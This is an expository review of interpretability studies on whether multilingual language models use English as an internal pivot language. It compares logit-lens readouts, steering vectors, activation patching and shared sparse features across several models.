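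Low token energy is consistent with this view but does not establish it. It implies that most of the state is not devoted to the next token, but the rest may not be neutral between languages. A state that held an English translation along with a lot of grammar and context would also have low energy. Energy reaches only about 30% even in the last layers, where the model is clearly producing a Chinese word, so the difference between a "concept" and a "word" is modest on this scale. The state may also contain information about Chinese in the middle layers even though the lens assigns no probability to 花 there, because the lens barely detects directions perpendicular to the tokens.

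They accordingly qualify their answer to the question in their title, accepting that English could be called a pivot in a semantic sense but not a purely lexical one. Later work sometimes drops this qualification. For example, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) cites their results as suggesting that models "internally translate to English".

Models do sometimes translate into English when they write out their intermediate steps. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studies agents, which are language models that call external tools, and gives them a translation tool. Many of them translate a task into English, plan in English and then answer. In runs of matched length, removing the tool from four models made their answers less consistent across languages, in proportion to how much they had relied on translating. Instructions to reason in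 the language of the task had almost no effect, with compliance below 1%. The paper presents this behaviour as a counterpart to the findings of Wendler and colleagues. But once an agent has written an English sentence, it processes that sentence as new input, starting from the first layer. This does not happen within the single pass that produces 花, so the agents' behaviour cannot establish what the middle layers contain.

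### Nouns and verbs more than grammatical words

The single-word prompts are also weak evidence about ordinary sentences, which contain articles and prepositions as well as nouns. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the logit lens while four models wrote freely in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the words "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun) appeared in English in earlier layers, but the grammatical words "du" and "le" did not. In a Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the verb "kweken" (to grow), so the model may have prepared the word in advance.

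To measure this more widely, the researchers had each model write 720 sentences. For every word, they collected the English words that the lens had produced across the layers and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether any was an exact translation or close synonym. If so, they counted the word as "routed" through English. They checked 100 of these judgements by hand. Nouns and verbs were often routed through English, but prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely were in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B, a model built to cover 23 languages.

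When writing Mandarin, Gemma-2-27B routed 71% of its words through English, Mixtral-8x22B 69%, Llama-3.1-70B 55% and Aya 41%. Schut and colleagues suggest that more multilingual training reduces the dependence on English, which would explain the highest and lowest rates. They also suggest that larger models have more room for separate representations. Aya's result doesn't support this second suggestion, because Aya has half as many parameters as Llama but the lowest rate.

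These percentages are hard to interpret. A word counts as routed if any of the collected tokens is a suitable English one, so there are many chances for a match, and the English token need not stay more probable than a French one for long. The criterion for a match is also loose. The instructions to GPT-4o give "how" as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop" (on which). Some words, such as the Dutch "water", are spelled the same in English, and the researchers mark these separately because nobody can tell which language they belong to. It would help to know how often the lens produces suitable English tokens for words that the model considered but did not write.

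The contrast between content words and grammatical words is more informative than the percentages, since both kinds of word were measured with the same procedure. The model may choose grammatical words directly in the output language, as Schut and colleagues propose, or the lens may show no English token because many of these words have no single English equivalent. French "du" corresponds to "of the", and the choice between "le" and "la" depends on the gender of a French noun. A model that represented grammar in a form shared by all languages might therefore also show no English token at this point.

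### Steering with vectors from English text

Schut and colleagues went beyond reading hidden states by adding vectors to them. A steering vector for a topic is the average hidden state of sentences about the topic minus the average for contrasting sentences, such as sentences about "good" minus sentences about "bad". During a run, the experimenter adds it to the hidden state at a chosen layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma\, v$$

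The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the steering. The experiment used a purpose-built dataset of 72 target words, with ten example sentences and ten open-ended prompts per word in each of five languages. A prompt such as "She took a" can continue with "bus", but also with "walk". A topic vector was added to push the model towards the target word, and a second vector to keep the output in the desired language. Steering counted as successful if the target word appeared in the sentence and the text did not descend into repetition or nonsense.

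Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. For a French sentence about animals, an English animal vector was typically more effective than a French one. English vectors were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from every language should have worked equally well if all languages shared the middle layers equally. They infer that models choose content words in a space centred on English.

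This experiment is stronger evidence than the logit lens because it changes what the model writes and constructs the vectors without using the unembedding. The inference still depends on how accurately each vector captures its topic. Both sets of sentences used to construct a French vector are in French, so subtraction removes the constant difference between French and other languages. This leaves the direction of the topic plus an error from the small sample and the model's weaker French. Llama-3.1-70B splits the English target words into 1.39 tokens on average and the French ones into 2.03, which may make the French states noisier. A more accurate vector would steer better even in a language-neutral space.

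Topic vectors from different languages had a cosine of about 0.8 with each other. Two independent estimates of the same direction would also have a cosine of 0.8 if the error in each had a quarter of the squared length of the signal. But error alone probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Schut and colleagues could increase the similarity by adding a language vector, so the topic vectors retained some information about language. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could estimate the English vectors from fewer or noisier sentences until they were as reliable as the French ones, and then compare the steering again.

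A real advantage for English vectors would not decide between Schut's and Wendler's descriptions. If concepts lie closer to English, as Wendler and colleagues propose, vectors from English text would probably also fit them better. The result mainly counts against a third position, that the space favors no language. Schut and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile the studies. A model may encode a concept in several forms but use only some of them when it writes. The tasks also differ, since a model given a prompt with one correct answer puts most of the probability on a single token, whereas free writing allows many continuations.

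Other results in their study fit a shared representation with a separable language component. They asked models for capital cities in two languages and mixed the hidden states of the two prompts:

$$h_\alpha = \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

If both hidden states are the sum of "Ottawa" and a language, a mixture of them keeps "Ottawa" at full strength and changes only the language. For most models, accuracy with the mixtures fell between the accuracies for the two languages, although the models tended to answer in English. When the researchers damaged a prompt and restored individual hidden states, the facts became recoverable at similar layers in every language. This does not show that the languages use identical vectors, but the mixtures would probably fail if each language stored "Ottawa" in an unrelated direction.

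### Different probes, different languages

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, asked whether the language a hidden state appears to be in depends on the probe used. They applied three probes to up to 12 models and 27 languages. The logit lens and the tuned lens estimate which language the model could produce from a state. The third, a Gaussian mixture, compares the state with the states that occur when the model reads each language.

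To fit the mixture, they ran up to 100 texts per language through the model and described the hidden states of each language at each layer by a bell-shaped cloud with a mean $\mu_\ell$ and a spread $\Sigma_\ell$. The probability that a new state *h* belongs to language $\ell$ is then

$$q(\ell \mid h) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\,\mu_\ell,\,\Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_k \mathcal{N}(h;\,\mu_k,\,\Sigma_k)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the density of the cloud at that point and the sum runs over all candidate languages. A state can be close to the French cloud and still produce English tokens under the logit lens. The two probes would then disagree without either having made an error in its own terms.

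They first used the logit lens on copying, cloze and translation prompts with known answers. Llama-2-7B often kept a high probability for the English word even when English was neither the source nor the target. This effect was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weaker still in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three, where the target language also took over earlier. The English lean that Wendler and colleagues found is therefore reproducible in Llama-2, but its strength doesn't carry over to every model. (Models trained mainly on languages other than English are a further test.)

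The probes differed most clearly on open-ended text. Bayazit and colleagues tested this with 882 exam questions in ten languages other than English. For the two lenses, they generated short continuations directly from the middle-layer states and used a program to identify their language. The plain logit lens gave English considerably more probability than in the tests with known answers. The tuned lens shifted probability to the language of the question. The Gaussian mixture also gave that language more probability and English less than the logit lens did, particularly between 50% and 75% of the way through the model's layers. The gap between the mixture and the logit lens was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, where the logit lens still gave English a high probability while the mixture already favoured the language of the question.

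The models also differed in how the mixture's estimate changed from layer to layer. Bayazit and colleagues call the highest probability given to any language "dominance" and count a "pivot" when the most probable language differs from the prompt's.

| Model | Accuracy on multilingual questions | Gaussian mixture across the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | dominance falls early and recovers later; pivots to English and to other languages |
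| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | dominance stays high at almost every layer |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | dominance falls early and recovers later; a temporary but pronounced rise in pivots to English |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | dominance stays low until late; pivots almost entirely to languages other than English |

The methods disagree most clearly on OLMo-2. Its training centred on English and its decoded continuations keep an English bias, yet the mixture shows the languages clearly separated through nearly the whole network. Aya complicates a simple rule that the mixture shows less English, because there the mixture shows a temporary English phase. How multilingual a model is doesn't fully predict these patterns. The subject of the questions and the set of candidate languages mattered much less than the model or the probe, although a longer list of languages lowered each one's dominance.

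Averages can hide some of the disagreement between the logit lens and the mixture. Both give English little probability in Apertus, but when Bayazit and colleagues compared them prompt by prompt, on a separate set of sentences in 21 languages, the two methods seldom produced the same top language. They agreed even less often for Apertus than for OLMo-2. The mixture sometimes gave one unrelated language more probability than the language of the question.

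### Why no probe can settle the matter alone

A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it can erase the English lean it is supposed to detect. It needs only a faint trace of the target language to do this. In the toy example with "flower" and 花, a small component on the language axis changed the winning language, and the lens's correction can amplify such a component. Bayazit and colleagues trained their tuned lenses on text balanced across 27 languages, so the training data gave ample support for this kind of correction. They agree that the tuned lens may partly shift the evidence towards the final language. A Turkish readout from the tuned lens therefore shows that the state contains information about Turkish, but the state may still favour English tokens.

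The plain logit lens avoids this problem, but on some models it has the biases that Belrose and colleagues found. Its results also depend on scoring choices. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) adds up synonyms in 13 languages and applies a threshold of 0.1 to avoid false matches, whereas Wendler and colleagues compare the target word with its English counterpart. Unlike Wendler and colleagues, Bayazit and colleagues keep words that begin with the same token in English and the target language, so that token can count for both.

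The Gaussian mixture doesn't depend on the vocabulary in this way, but it is close to being a language classifier, which can tell languages apart even where they share a representation of meaning. It can also turn small differences into near-certainty. Suppose the mean states of two languages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 1,000 independent dimensions. A typical state from the first language then has log-odds of 1,000 × 0.1² / 2 = 5 in favour of that language, or about 150 to 1, even though the two distributions overlap almost entirely in each dimension. A high probability for French therefore doesn't mean that most of the state is specific to French, just as a high probability for "flower" doesn't mean that most of it is English.

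Bayazit and colleagues stress that they have no ground truth for choosing between the probes. Researchers can test a part-of-speech probe against words labeled by hand, but no such labels exist for the language of a hidden state. In the fleur prompt, we know that the source word is French and the answer Chinese, but we cannot infer from this which language, if any, to assign to layer 50 of Llama-2-70B. The term "latent language" may not refer to one property, since a hidden state's similarity to English input and its closeness to English output tokens can vary independently.

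Most of the models in their comparison have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the comparison relies mainly on one way of fitting the mixture and includes no interventions. An intervention could test whether later layers use the English-looking part of the state to produce the answer, which all three probes leave open. If the model still chose 花 after that part was removed, the English readout would be largely a by-product of where the tokens lie. The claim that the model works through English would be considerably stronger if removing that part also removed the concept of a flower.

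## Swapping concepts and languages between prompts

Activation patching can test whether a model's later layers use a concept that is independent of language, which similarity scores and the logit lens can't establish. Suppose "Buch" and "livre" (both "book") produce nearly the same vector at layer 15, and the logit lens turns both into "book". The later layers could still compute the Chinese word using only the small part of the vectors that differs. If they use a language-independent concept instead, then patching a concept from a German prompt into a French one should make the model express the new concept without changing the language of its answer.

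### Copying one hidden state

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues ran this test on Llama-2-7B in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024). They used translation prompts with five solved examples, much like the fleur prompt. In their illustration, the source prompt is to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt is to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. While the model processed the target prompt, they replaced the hidden state at the last position, the opening quotation mark, with the state from the source prompt at the same layer. The remaining layers could still attend to everything else in the target prompt, including the French word and the Chinese examples.

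The answer can be the word for "book" or "lemon", in Italian or Chinese. Dumas and colleagues measured the probability of each of these four answers for 200 pairs of prompts, patching one layer at a time. They took synonyms from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, so that "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" all count as French for "shop". They excluded pairs of concepts whose words could begin with the same token.

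| Patched layer | Answer | Concept from | Language from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon) | target prompt | target prompt |
| 12–16 | limone (lemon) | target prompt | source prompt |
| 16–31 | libro (book) | source prompt | source prompt |

Up to layer 11, the copied state makes no difference, so it contains nothing about Italian or books that the later layers use. Dumas and colleagues checked this with source prompts that paired random words in random languages and therefore defined no task. Copying the state from these prompts also made no difference up to layer 11. A source prompt with no examples, however, lowered the probability of the right answer starting at layer 4. They suggest that the early layers turn the quotation mark into a general marker for where the translation goes. When they replaced the quotation marks in the random prompts with @ signs, the patch lowered the probability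 of the right answer in the first few layers but had very little effect in layers 5 to 11, presumably because the model had already converted both symbols into the same marker.

When the state is copied between layers 12 and 16, the model still answers with the word for lemon, but in Italian ("limone"). The copied state must therefore specify Italian as the output language, and the later layers don't override this, even though they still have access to the Chinese examples. The state doesn't yet contain the concept of a book, because the model still gets the concept of a lemon from the French word. From about layer 16, the copied state also contains the concept of a book. The output language therefore reaches the last position before the concept does. This order applies only to the last position, and the position of the French word may represent the concept of a lemon much earlier. In Llama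 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, the "limone" phase is less pronounced, so the two steps probably overlap more.

A patch in the last layers may carry only the finished word "libro", which makes it weak evidence about concepts. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) controls for a similar problem in multiple-choice questions by comparing a patch from the English version of a question with a patch from an unrelated English question that has the same answer letter. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) found that a patch can also change the output language without carrying any relevant content, using states taken from unrelated sentences.

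### Independent or entangled

The book in Chinese, 书, never becomes the likely answer in this experiment. By the time the copied state contains the book, it also contains Italian. Dumas and colleagues therefore consider two hypotheses that both fit the results. Under independence, the representation of concept *C* in language $\ell$ is a sum,

$$z_{C,\ell} = z_C + z_\ell$$

with the two parts in perpendicular subspaces, so that either can change without the other. Under entanglement, no such split exists. The model represents a German book and a French book as different things, and changing the language also changes the concept.

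A model that represents concepts independently of language needs one mapping from concepts to words for each output language. If concepts and language are entangled, it needs one for each ordered pair of languages, so ten languages would require 90 mappings instead of 10.

The toy example with "dog" and "chien" satisfies independence because its two languages differ only by a constant offset. If the French region were also rotated relative to the English one, no single offset would map one language onto the other and the representation would be entangled, even though the CKA between the languages would still be 1. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) calls two properties causally separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. Such properties correspond to roughly perpendicular directions only under a suitable inner product, so ordinary cosine similarity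 can be misleading.

### A concept averaged over five languages

To make the model output 书, the Chinese word for "book", Dumas and colleagues moved the patch from the quotation mark to the last token of the word to be translated. The model seems to transfer the concept from that token to the last position in the prompt over several layers (about 16 to 20), so they replaced the token's state at a chosen layer and at every later one. When they replaced the French word's states with the German word's, the model gave 书 a very high probability as long as the patch started no later than layer 15. After that layer, the model has already begun to transfer the concept of lemon to the last position.

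Both hypotheses predict this outcome. Copying the German word's states from the first layer onwards is much the same as typing the German word into the prompt, and a model with a dedicated German-to-Chinese mapping could translate it. The decisive experiment instead patches in the average state of the same concept from *k* prompts in different languages. Under independence, this average is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{C,\ell_i} = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

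The concept is fully preserved, and only the language part becomes a mixture. If concept and language are entangled, Dumas and colleagues expect an incoherent blend of five language-specific concepts, which should lower the probability of 书.

The source prompts had German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages. The target prompt was again French to Chinese. Over 200 examples, the probability of the correct Chinese word rose above the level reached with a single source prompt, again for patches that started at layers 0 to 15. A control that averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts, which differed only in their solved examples, brought no gain. The benefit therefore comes from mixing languages, not from averaging out the peculiarities of individual prompts. The same improvement appeared in Llama-2-70B,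 Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

They then tested whether a model could define a concept from its averaged hidden states. The target prompt lists words with short definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and ends with a new word to define. They replaced that word's hidden states with the average for another concept, this time at every layer, and let the model write the definition. They then used a separate sentence-embedding model to measure how close the text was to BabelNet's definitions of the concept. Llama-2-7B's definitions in English, Chinese and French scored about as well as, or better than, those it wrote when given the word directly. It made little difference whether the averaged states came from translation prompts or definition prompts. Results were similar for other models, including Gemma 2 2B.

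This is a useful addition because a definition takes many tokens and mostly avoids the word itself, so the averaged state must hold more than the first token of a translation. But the score is coarse, so a definition that fits a lime nearly as well as a lemon would probably also come close to the reference.

### Why an average might work

Chinese is both the output language of the main experiment and one of the five input languages, so the average includes the state of the word the model has to produce. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) removed this overlap by patching EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages, with averages that excluded English and both languages of the target prompt. To translate French into English, for example, they averaged over 42 ordered pairs of seven other languages. They used 398 nouns with human translations,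 a larger and more varied set than the picturable words of Dumas and colleagues. They also required the model to produce the complete word, because a correct first token can begin a wrong word, as when "organ" becomes "organizer".

For most language pairs, patching in the average gave accuracy at least as good as the model's ordinary translation of the same word, and this was already true early in training. The effect therefore does not depend on the overlap with Chinese. In a second control, the concept came from a prompt that only copies English words. For answers in Chinese or Russian, this English state did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes did worse. If the shared space were simply English, the English state should have done better.

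Körner and colleagues also examined where the gains came from. French "avocat" means both "attorney" and "avocado". EuroLLM on its own sometimes chose "avocado", but with the averaged state it chose "attorney", the expected answer. Most languages use separate words for the two, so averaging strengthens the shared meaning and dilutes the other. In other cases, the patch stopped the model from copying the input. With the patch, the model translated French "tour" as "tower" instead of leaving it as "tour". These gains are real, but they come from choosing a sense or from translating instead of copying, not from better knowledge of the vocabulary. For rare words, the patched translation was more often wrong, and for French and Spanish inputs it did worse than the unpatched one.

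Removing ambiguity in this way presupposes a shared representation, at least roughly, since the attorney senses from different languages can only reinforce each other if they point in similar directions or have the same effect on later layers. The second possibility, the same effect from different directions, is a problem for the argument of Dumas and colleagues, who compare averaging to a majority vote. Suppose that five languages store "book" in five perpendicular directions, which is about as entangled as a representation can be. Averaging reduces the component in each direction to a fifth of its strength. Llama models rescale each hidden state to a standard length before a layer processes it, which raises every component to $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 45% of full strength. If each language has its own mapping into Chinese and the mappings respond in proportion to their input, all five push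 towards 书, with a combined push of 5 × 0.45 ≈ 2.2 times that of a single language. An entangled model could then also gain from averaging over languages but not from averaging over German prompts, as in the experiment. The predicted interference would occur only if the mappings failed to respond to a weakened input.

This alternative is not very plausible, because Llama-2 would have had to learn separate mappings into Chinese from Dutch, Russian and so on, using a corpus with very little Chinese. But the averaging experiment doesn't exclude it. One could test it by computing the direction of "book" from German, Dutch and Russian, removing that direction from the state of the Spanish word, and asking the model to translate the word. The translation should fail if the languages share a code for the concept, but not if Spanish has its own.

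Even without separate mappings, the codes may differ between languages. Suppose five unit vectors represent "book", one per language, with a cosine of 0.8 between any two. Their average has a cosine of about 0.92 with each of them, so later layers that can read one of the vectors can probably read the average too. Patching therefore supports the claim that the codes are compatible enough for later layers to treat them as interchangeable. This is stronger evidence than a high CKA, because nobody fitted a rotation between the languages before copying the states. It does not show that the code is strictly language-free, and the remaining differences could hold shades of meaning that vary between languages. Dumas and colleagues did not test words such as German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature when alone in the woods), and they leave open whether concepts and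 languages are entangled in subtler ways.

### Swapping one part at a time

Copying a whole hidden state at the last position could not combine a new concept with the old language. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, did this by copying less. Attention in each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each reading from earlier positions in its own pattern. Feucht and colleagues searched for heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens. They scored each head on a repetition task without translation, by how much it raised the probability of a word's second token before the word's first token had been repeated.

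They then copied the outputs of the 80 highest-scoring heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, at the last position. Llama-2-7B answered with the concept from the first prompt, in Chinese. Another set of heads, the function-vector heads, carries information about the task the examples define. Copying their outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one switched the answer to English and left the concept unchanged. This supports independence more directly than the averages do, since one intervention changes only the concept and the other only the language. The separation is incomplete, however, because in each of the two Llama models tested, the same head ranks first on both lists.

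Other interventions also suggest a partial separation. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) describes a task in which the model must infer the output language from examples. Copying the full hidden state from a run with the right rule recovered 72.0% of the lost accuracy. Copying only a 92-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional state recovered 40.5%. A small part of the state thus accounts for much, but not all, of its effect on which language the model selects.

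All these prompts involve single words, whereas translating a sentence also requires word order, agreement and a choice between senses in context. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) goes a step further with phrases and short sentences. In one example, the base prompt asks for "I saw the green car" in French and has reached "J'ai vu la", where the next word should be "voiture" (car), since this adjective follows the noun in French. The other prompt asks for "I saw the red chair" in Dutch, where the adjective comes first. Copying the last state from the Dutch prompt into the French one changes Llama 3 8B's prediction in three steps:

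- from layer 14, "verte" (French for "green"), with Dutch word order but a French word and the original concept
- from layer 17, "groene" (Dutch for "green"), with the language switched as well
- from layer 19, "rode" (Dutch for "red"), with everything taken from the Dutch prompt

In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, syntax switched first, then language, then concept. In the ninth, syntax and language switched at the same layer. The effect on syntax alone was generally modest, and negligible in mGPT. The result agrees with Dumas and colleagues that language comes before concept, but also suggests that the single term $z_\ell$ is too simple, because part of what distinguishes Dutch from French arrives earlier than the rest. For whole sentences, *Translation Heads* (2026) likewise reports that some attention heads mainly determine the target language and others preserve the meaning,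 with minimal overlap.

### The reverse order in factual recall

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, patched the last position in a different task and found that language comes second. Their models complete factual statements such as "The capital of France is", which have a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an object to predict (Paris). They always copied the state from an English statement into another statement, and varied which parts the two shared.

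| English statement copied from | Statement copied into | Telling answer | What the copied state contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Berlin | the relation, but not yet the object |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es (Germany's capital is) | Berlin, in its English spelling | the relation and the language, but not yet the object |
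| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es (France's official language is) | París, in its Spanish spelling | the relation, but not yet the language |

The third row is the most important for determining the order in which relation and language reach the last position. In this row, the model answers the question from the English statement in Spanish. This happened often in the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM, both of which generate text left to right. The relation therefore arrives first, and the language follows just before the model extracts the object. Fierro and colleagues conclude that relation and language are separate in these models, which agrees with the independence hypothesis even though the order differs.

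The two orders conflict less than they seem to, because "relation" and "concept" play different roles. In factual recall, the relation specifies an operation, and the model applies it to the subject. In a translation prompt, the operation is "put this word into Chinese", so the output language is part of the instruction. Fierro and colleagues make this point by describing the last state as a function vector, meaning a state that encodes the task. On this reading, the model first represents the task and then retrieves what the task applies to, in both translation and factual recall. The language comes early in translation because the task is undefined without it. In factual recall, the model can identify that the answer should be a capital before it determines how to spell it.

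*Relation Before Entity* (2026) supports the general part of this explanation. In fill-in-the-blank prompts about relations such as capitals, plurals and opposites, the relation took effect at the last position 10 to 16 tested layers before the entity did. Information about the entity was available early at the entity's own position, much as the concept is available at the word to be translated in Dumas and colleagues' experiments.

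The studies also used different models, and those used by Fierro and colleagues were trained on a more even mix of languages than Llama-2. That is probably not the main cause. *Separating Syntax from Language* found that language arrives before concept in mGPT, whose training data has no dominant language, so the early arrival of language in translation isn't limited to models trained mostly on English. Architecture does matter, because in mT5, which has a separate encoder for the input, relation and language reach the last position at about the same layers. Fierro and colleagues suggest that mT5's decoder can access the finished encoding of the input at every layer, so it doesn't need to collect the parts in stages.

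In these results, the model does not first select an answer and then convert it into the right language. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) proposes such a pipeline for multilingual recall, with an English-centred mechanism followed by conversion in the late layers. If XGLM and EuroLLM worked this way, copying the state from "France's capital is" into the Spanish statement about Germany should often have produced "París", because the state would already determine the object but not the language. Fierro and colleagues rarely saw that answer.

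## Features and circuits that several languages share

The patching experiments copied whole hidden states or the combined output of many attention heads. A hidden state that represents the concept of a book also contains much other information, so these experiments cannot identify which part of the state the languages share. Sparse dictionaries allow a finer test because they split a state into features that researchers can examine and alter one at a time.

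### Active in both languages or useful in both

The usual test for a shared feature is whether it activates on a text and on its translation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this test to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. They took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and listed the features that activated anywhere in each text at each layer. If *A* and *B* are the lists for a paragraph and its translation, the overlap is

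$$\mathrm{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Lindsey and colleagues measured how many active features a paragraph shares with its translation, and compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. They needed this baseline because some features, such as one for commas, would activate on almost any paragraph. Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly language-specific, while those in the middle were more often shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku also showed more sharing than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either English or French. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that sharing grows with scale, but two models are weak evidence for a trend.

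A feature that activates in two languages may not affect the output equally in both. Suppose a "flower" feature activates with strength 5 on the English and Chinese versions of a prompt, adding 5 times its vector to the residual stream each time. If that vector has a dot product of 0.6 with the unembedding row for "flower" and 0.1 with the row for 花, the feature directly raises the score of "flower" by 3 and that of 花 by only 0.5. Taken separately, these increases raise the odds of "flower" about twentyfold and those of 花 by about 65%. Judged by activation alone, the feature is fully shared, but other features have to provide most of the increase in the score of 花.

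A model can also connect shared parts differently depending on the language. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the capital of the country where the actress Anna Faris is a citizen. The model answered "Washington" in English and "Toronto" in Italian. The neurons that represent the United States respond in several languages, and one attention head is important in both versions of the question. This head picks up information from the United States neurons in English but from the Canada neurons in Italian. When the researchers amplified the United States neurons tenfold and suppressed the Canada neurons, the Italian answer changed to "Washington".

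### The antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To trace how features lead to an answer, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). An SAE rewrites a hidden state, whereas a transcoder imitates a computation. It takes the input of a feed-forward network and predicts the output from a small number of active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

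$$z_\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, h_\ell + b_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'}\, z_\ell + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the input to the feed-forward network at layer $\ell$, $z_\ell$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{m}_{\ell'}$ is the predicted output at layer $\ell'$. The matrices *W* and offsets *b* are learned, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for active features, which keeps most of $z_\ell$ at zero. Since one feature can write to many layers, a concept that persists through the network doesn't need a new feature at each layer.

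The CLT for Haiku has 30 million features. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feed-forward networks with it, added correction terms for its errors on the given prompt, and kept the original attention patterns fixed. They could then calculate how strongly each feature influences every other feature and the output. The strongest influences form an attribution graph, which is a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. They tested such hypotheses by altering the features in the original model.

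Their multilingual example asks for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and ends with an opening quotation mark. The graphs contain a group of features for each of three parts of the task: the operation (find an antonym), the operand ("small") and the language. Replacing any one group changed the corresponding part of the answer:

| Part | Features removed | Features inserted | Answer |
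|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | antonym features at the last position, middle layers | synonym features | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | early features for size, on the word for "small" | features for temperature | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | features for the prompt's language at the last position, first few layers | those for another language | the opposite of "small" in the other language |

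Synonym and temperature features taken from English prompts produced appropriate French and Chinese answers when added to prompts in those languages. This is the study's best evidence that the features have similar functions across languages. The synonym features took effect only at about four times their strength in the original prompt, and the experiment used six times, which pushed the model well outside its normal range. But simply disrupting the model would be unlikely to produce the right synonym in three languages.

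The example also shows that a feature can be active in all three languages without being influential in all of them. Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues call multilingual, 20 (about three quarters) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (just over a third) were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after the researchers removed the weaker connections.

English has a privileged role in this circuit. The shared features for "large" often have stronger direct effects on the English word than on its translations, which depend more on additional features, such as one for saying "large" in French. The features for an English quotation mark promote the English answer mainly by suppressing other features that would otherwise suppress "large" in English and favour it in another language. Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe the representation as multilingual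 with English as the default output. This would also explain the English readouts of the logit lens, since the lens leaves out the later features that select French or Chinese.

The example comes from a set of successful cases. Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also leave out a central step, because the method takes attention patterns as given and the antonym features seem to act by changing those patterns.

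### Grammatical features in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, tested a wider range of languages but only one layer. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 16, the middle of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. To find features for grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense, they used sentences with grammatical annotations in 23 languages. They trained a separate classifier for each combination of concept and language, such as gender in French, and then estimated how much each feature contributes to the classifier's output *m*:

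$$\mathrm{effect}_i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\left(a_i^{\text{patch}} - a_i^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

The activation $a_i$ of feature *i* differs between the original sentence and a contrasting one, and the derivative measures how sensitive the classifier is to that activation. Together, the difference and the derivative approximate activation patching without a separate run for every feature. In practice, Brinkmann and colleagues used a more accurate variant that requires more computation.

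The comparison used the 32 features with the largest effects for each concept and language. The overlap across languages reached 50% for some concepts, which for two lists of 32 means about 21 features in common. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Two random lists from a dictionary of this size would rarely share a single feature, so a more demanding comparison is with lists for different concepts, which overlapped by 13.9% on average. Masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 40.6%, probably because words like French "il" mark both at once. Llama, trained mainly on English, showed about as much sharing as Aya.

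Removing every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages reduced the classifiers' accuracy to an average of 61% in Llama, which Brinkmann and colleagues describe as near chance. Two languages is a lenient criterion, since French and Spanish could meet it by themselves. But removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features still reduced accuracy to 64%.

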